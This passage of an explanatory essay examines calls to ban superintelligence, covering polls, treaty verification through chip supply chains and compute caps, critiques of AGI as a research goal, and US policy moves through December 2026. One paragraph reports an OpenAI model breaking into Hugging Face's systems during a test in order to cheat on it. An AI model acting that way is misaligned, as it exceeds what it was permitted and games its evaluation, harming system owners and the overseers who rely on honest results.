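The signatories are an unusually mixed group. *Prominent Scientists, Faith Leaders, Policymakers and Artists Call for a Prohibition* (Hardin, 2026) lists the AI pioneers Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, five Nobel laureates, Trump's former adviser Steve Bannon, Obama's national security adviser Susan Rice, a retired chairman of the US Joint Chiefs of Staff, two evangelical leaders and the Pope's adviser on AI. The statement has more than 71,000 signatures, including 5,000 from a petition by the campaign group Ekō. The list shows that opposition to superintelligence crosses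 party lines, but most of the famous signatories have no special knowledge of AI.

The statement doesn't specify how to test whether either condition has been met, or which scientists and which country's public would have to agree. The computer scientist Stuart Russell, who signed it, said it was "not a ban or even a moratorium in the usual sense", only a demand for adequate safety measures. In practice it would work as a ban for as long as experts disagreed, and they are far from agreeing.

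### What the poll found

Alongside the statement, the institute published a poll, Bryson Gillette's *Opinions on Advanced AI Development* (2025), which surveyed 2,000 American adults in the weeks before the launch. Transformer's *Meghan Markle, Steve Bannon and Pope's AI advisor call for superintelligence ban* reports that 30 per cent thought nobody should ever develop superhuman AI, and another 34 per cent would allow it only once it was confirmed that people could control it and make it safe. Only 16 per cent would leave it to normal business or build it as fast as possible.

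Max Tegmark, president of the Future of Life Institute, summed up its survey as "95% of Americans don't want a race to superintelligence". This overstates the result. The institute's own summary, *The U.S. Public Wants Regulation (or Prohibition) of Expert‑Level and Superhuman AI* (2025), reports that 5 per cent wanted development "as quickly as possible", but the other 95 per cent include people who were happy with ordinary commercial development and people with no firm view.

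The figures also call for caution for other reasons. Before answering, respondents read that many researchers think AI could go from expert level to superhuman within months or even weeks, which may have alarmed some respondents. Some answers also conflict. Among people who work in AI, 52 per cent supported unrestricted development, yet heavily regulated development was the most popular approach with them, so some must have supported both.

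People who knew more about AI were more worried. Among those who scored highest on a quiz about what AI can already do, 79 per cent called possible extinction a good reason not to develop superhuman AI, compared with 48 per cent of the lowest scorers. This is some evidence that the fear doesn't come from ignorance, but the quiz gave credit for knowing that AI can deceive people and resist being shut down, so it partly measured whether people had heard about the dangers.

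Other surveys support the general finding. The University of Maryland's Program for Public Consultation surveyed 1,202 adults in the summer of 2025, and its director concluded that Americans are wary of government regulation but warier of unconstrained AI. The Annenberg Public Policy Center's *Many Americans Pessimistic about AI's Impact* reports that people in both parties think the government has done too little. The evidence that Americans want caution is solid, but the figures on superhuman AI come from a group that was campaigning for a ban.

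### Could anyone verify a ban?

*We Need an International Treaty to Ban Superintelligence* (Miotti, 2026) argues that governments could enforce such a treaty because advanced AI depends on a few suppliers. TSMC in Taiwan makes nearly all the most advanced AI chips, ASML in the Netherlands is the only maker of the machines that print them, and Nvidia designs most of them. The largest data centres use as much power as a small city and are easy to see from space. Researchers have already used free satellite images to follow the construction of one in the United Arab Emirates. Member countries could use export controls and sanctions against those that did not join.

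Jerry Kaplan, who teaches at Stanford (and is not Anthropic's Jared Kaplan), replied in Persuasion's *The Misguided Panic About Superintelligence*. He calls the fear misguided for three reasons:

- Intelligence isn't a measurable quantity.
- Self-improvement runs into limits, just as no browser can fetch a page before the user asks for it.
- Computers have no goals except those that people give them.

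The first two reasons resemble the objections raised by Chilson and Schwitzgebel and by Thorstad. Like those objections, they don't rule out a machine capable enough to be dangerous.

For the third, Kaplan cites the incident in which an OpenAI model broke into the systems of Hugging Face. OpenAI had switched off the model's safeguards and told it to pursue advanced attacks as part of a test. The model broke out to cheat on the test, then reported its results, which Kaplan takes as proof that it had no aims of its own. But a machine that pursues the goal it was given by methods its owner never intended, as this one did by Kaplan's own account, can be dangerous whether or not it "wants" anything. The early steps of Yudkowsky and Soares's argument require little more than that.

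Kaplan's practical objections are better. He writes that no test separates a superintelligent system from today's AI, and that nobody can tell which research leads to one. Data centres also have many uses, such as mining bitcoin, streaming films and processing orders. He says that assuming a large one must be for superintelligence is like assuming that every speedboat off South America carries drugs.

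His examples of other uses are weak, because bitcoin miners use their own specialised chips and film streaming doesn't need thousands of the best AI processors. Inspectors could track the chips instead of the buildings, but the same chips can train a model for drug design or a much more dangerous one. Scher (2025), in *What Would it Take to Stop the Development of Superintelligence?*, proposes a treaty but concedes that it would be hard to tell benign AI from dangerous AI.

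A limit on computing power would avoid the need for that judgement. Miotti (2023), in *An international treaty to implement a global compute cap*, proposed banning any AI system above an agreed amount of computation, which inspectors could at least measure. But better algorithms keep lowering the amount a given system needs. At Genewein and colleagues' threefold yearly gain, developers could match today's performance after five years with 1/243 of the computation. At the newer estimate of a sixfold yearly gain, they would need only 1/7,776. Governments would have to keep lowering the cap, and would eventually have to police quite ordinary computers. Miotti himself expects that monitoring could become impossible within a few years, and gives this as a reason to act soon. His treaty would therefore probably delay superintelligence rather than prevent it permanently.

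On the website for their book, Yudkowsky and Soares offer *A Draft of a Treaty, with Annotations*. In *Wouldn't some nations reject a ban?* they cite nuclear, biological and chemical weapons treaties as precedents for checking compliance. The precedents are mixed. The Soviet Union signed the 1972 convention against biological weapons, which had no inspectors, then ran a huge secret programme for about two decades. The 1968 nuclear treaty let five countries keep their bombs, but a ban on superintelligence would have to prevent anyone from building even the first. But a giant data centre is much harder to hide than a germ laboratory. For now, governments could probably verify a ban on the largest training runs, but not a ban on research.

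### Six traps

The case against the goal doesn't depend on extinction. Blili-Hamelin, Graziul and colleagues (2025), in *Stop treating 'AGI' as the north-star goal of AI research*, urge researchers to stop organising their field around AGI. They describe six "traps" that already make it hard to choose good goals, and argue that talk of AGI makes each of them worse:

- **Illusion of Consensus.** People use the same word and assume that they agree on the goal. Two laboratories can both pursue AGI while planning very different machines.
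- **Supercharging Bad Science.** A vague goal leads to claims that nobody can refute. Researchers have described a model that linked objects to their visual context as showing "imagination", without checking whether this resembled human imagination. They may also explore freely and then present what they found as though they had set out to test it.
- **Presuming Value-Neutrality.** Researchers present a choice about values as a purely technical matter. One example is the Legg-Hutter score, which involves a choice about which tasks matter most.
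- **Goal Lottery.** Luck or money decides which goals win. Deep learning revived in the 2010s partly because chips that were good at parallel processing happened to be available, and researchers now chase benchmark records because records bring money and fame.
- **Generality Debt.** Developers promise that a system will be able to do anything, and so put off deciding what it is for. Researchers use "general" in at least eight senses, such as handling many tasks or coping with unfamiliar data. An engineer can test a bridge for the loads it will carry, but nobody can test a machine for every possible use.
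- **Normalized Exclusion.** A few rich companies set goals for everyone, without the people affected or experts from other fields. Image-recognition software that labelled Black people as gorillas still had the problem more than eight years after it came to light.

They want researchers to set specific goals, pursue many of them at once and include more people in choosing them. They also consider the reply that better definitions of AGI would solve the problem, and credit Morris and colleagues with avoiding some of the traps. But they think people want AGI as a goal mainly because it would unite the field, which conflicts with having many goals. They also think the word now carries too much hype for a better definition to rescue it.

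The first and fifth traps describe the companies' statements about superintelligence very well. The others are common in research that has nothing to do with AGI, and the paper doesn't compare fields with and without such a goal, so it can't show how much worse the goal of AGI makes them. If the field must have one overall goal, the paper proposes "supporting and benefiting human beings". Altman and Zuckerberg would readily accept that goal, so it is a good example of the Illusion of Consensus.

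### Specialists instead of generalists

One alternative is to build systems that excel at particular jobs, as Microsoft says it will do with its "humanist superintelligence". An existing example of a specialized system is AlphaFold, which has predicted the structures of some 200 million proteins but can't write an email or plan an attack.

Goldfeder, Wyder and colleagues (2026), including the deep learning pioneer Yann LeCun, turn this into a goal for the whole field in *AI Must Embrace Specialization via Superhuman Adaptable Intelligence*. They argue that even humans aren't general, and give the example of Magnus Carlsen, the best human chess player, who is poor at chess compared with a computer. Hassabis and Musk object that this confuses general intelligence with universal intelligence, and that a brain could learn anything computable given enough time, memory and data. Goldfeder and colleagues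 reply that real brains have too little of these to handle more than a tiny fraction of possible problems.

Its proposed goal, superhuman adaptable intelligence, is AI "capable of adapting to exceed humans at any task humans can do" and of adapting to useful tasks that humans can't do. Developers would measure progress by how fast a system learns something new. The mathematical argument for this goal relies on the "no free lunch" theorem, which shows that no learning method beats all others when averaged over every possible problem. A system with limited resources should therefore concentrate on a few tasks. But most possible problems are meaningless noise, while the problems people care about have a lot in common. Mathematics helps with physics, for instance, and both help with engineering.

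The authors also argue that language models break down on long tasks because their errors accumulate. If a model has a 0.1 per cent chance of error at each step and one error ruins the result, it gets through 1,000 steps about 37 per cent of the time and 10,000 steps almost never. This assumes that the model can't notice and correct its mistakes. Today's agents can, which helps explain how they complete long tasks in METR's tests.

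Specialisation in AlphaFold's style would give up the breadth of a general system, including help with problems that cross several fields. Goldfeder and colleagues' version gives up much less, and it changes the method of AI development more than the goal. A system that could quickly learn to beat people at any task would count as superintelligent by most definitions. Goldfeder and colleagues also suggest combining specialists into larger systems, which is close to one of the routes to superintelligence that Genewein and colleagues describe.

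### Changing who decides

Other alternatives are about who controls AI. Under **Indigenous data governance**, a community decides how others may use its language, knowledge and records. In 2018 Te Hiku Media, a Māori broadcaster in New Zealand, asked speakers of te reo Māori for recordings and collected more than 300 hours in ten days. It used them to build speech recognition for the language. Its licence allows others to use the data only in ways that benefit Māori. Te Hiku gives up money and scale by not selling the recordings to a large technology company. It also needed tools that someone else had paid for, since it started with open-source software from Mozilla.

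A **worker-led data trust** would manage the data workers produce on the job and use it to bargain on their behalf. Worker Info Exchange, which a former Uber driver founded in Britain, wants to create one for drivers. In 2023 it helped drivers win a case in an Amsterdam appeal court, which ordered Uber and another company, Ola, to reveal more about automated decisions, including dismissals. Employers would lose some control and perhaps some efficiency. The workers' bargaining power also depends on having jobs that produce data, so a trust would be weakest against an AI that replaced them.

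A **citizens' assembly** brings together randomly chosen people to hear evidence and recommend a policy. Ireland asked 99 citizens to consider its ban on abortion from late 2016. Most favoured ending it, and in May 2018 two-thirds of voters agreed. Such an assembly could judge public support for superintelligence much better than a poll, because its members would have time to learn about the subject. But it would also be slower. The Irish process took about eighteen months, and if METR's trend continues, the length of task that AI can complete would increase 32-fold in that time. Belgium held a citizens' panel on AI in 2024, but its recommendations were not binding.

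All three show that people can develop and govern AI without aiming at superintelligence, but none of them would stop a company elsewhere from building it.

### What governments had done by December 2026

On 16 September 2026 a coalition that included Consumer Reports, Public Citizen and the Institute for Family Studies asked the US Senate for binding safety standards. In their letter, published by ARI (2026), they insisted that the government set the standards, not the companies. Two weeks later President Trump took the opposite approach with the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, a voluntary, one-page agreement, though he called it "morally binding", according to Basu (2026) in *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*. OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, xAI and Nvidia promised "four layers of controls and auditing", including outside evaluators and board oversight.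 Amodei signed it but called it only "a start".

The companies have since agreed to deadlines under the accord. They are to set up internal safety teams and hire external auditors by 31 December, and to have minimum standards for internal controls by 31 January 2027, according to *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor* in The Jerusalem Post. These steps may make development safer, but they don't limit what the companies build or how quickly they build it.

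Some members of Congress want to go further. *The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026) compares three proposals that would each create a new regulator and let the government block dangerous models. None had become law by 4 December.

| Proposal | Main feature |
| --- | --- |
| FRONTIER Act | The least prescriptive, with no binding federal safety standards |
| MONITOR Act | Developers need approval before releasing an advanced model |
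| SAFE AI Act (draft) | The government could limit how fast capabilities grow |

The SAFE AI Act matters most here because it rests on the idea that a legislature can set the pace of AI. Its three sponsors, one of them a Republican, announced it in *Jacobs, Maloy, Beyer Release Outline For Sweeping, Bipartisan AI Safety Legislation* (Office of Congresswoman Sara Jacobs, 2026). However, most of its measures would start only after eighteen months.

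Companies that want to slow down together face an antitrust problem. On 18 September, chatbot subscribers sued Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and SpaceXAI, alleging that the companies' leaders had made an illegal agreement by publicly supporting a slowdown, the Associated Press reported in *Lawsuit says Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google made illegal agreement on AI slowdown*. Amodei had asked the government for a narrow antitrust exemption for safety talks, while Altman had said that safety work needn't wait for one. In November, most of the antitrust experts who answered the US Chamber of Commerce's questions for *AI & Antitrust* opposed a formal exemption but welcomed official guidance.

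The lawsuit is only an allegation, so it doesn't prove that a slowdown is illegal, but it does make OpenAI's plan for laboratories to agree on a ceiling riskier. A limit set by law would avoid this risk, because companies that obey the same law aren't conspiring. The antitrust risk is therefore a reason for governments to act, and it does little to show that a slowdown is impossible.

### Is it inevitable?

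Public opinion would support some action. AP-NORC's *Most adults think AI is developing too fast* reports an October 2026 poll in which 64 per cent of American adults, including majorities of both parties, said AI was developing too fast and 8 per cent said too slowly. Our World in Data's *No matter how you ask, more Americans are negative than positive about AI* cites a September Quinnipiac poll in which 73 per cent of respondents were somewhat or very concerned that future AI could threaten human survival. But people can worry about AI without voting on it, and neither poll shows how much they would give up for a slowdown. Both polls also cover only the United States.

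The evidence counts against the claim that nobody could change course. AI still depends on a handful of suppliers, companies have accepted deadlines under political pressure, and legislators have drafted a legal power to limit the pace of development. The evidence is much weaker against the claim that nobody will. By December 2026, no American law limited how capable AI could become, and the one agreement the companies had signed did not require them to change their goal.

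Many people already seem to have accepted the weaker claim. In the 2025 poll, 67 per cent of Americans expected someone to develop superhuman AI, and 64 per cent opposed developing it under current conditions, so at least 31 per cent must have held both views.
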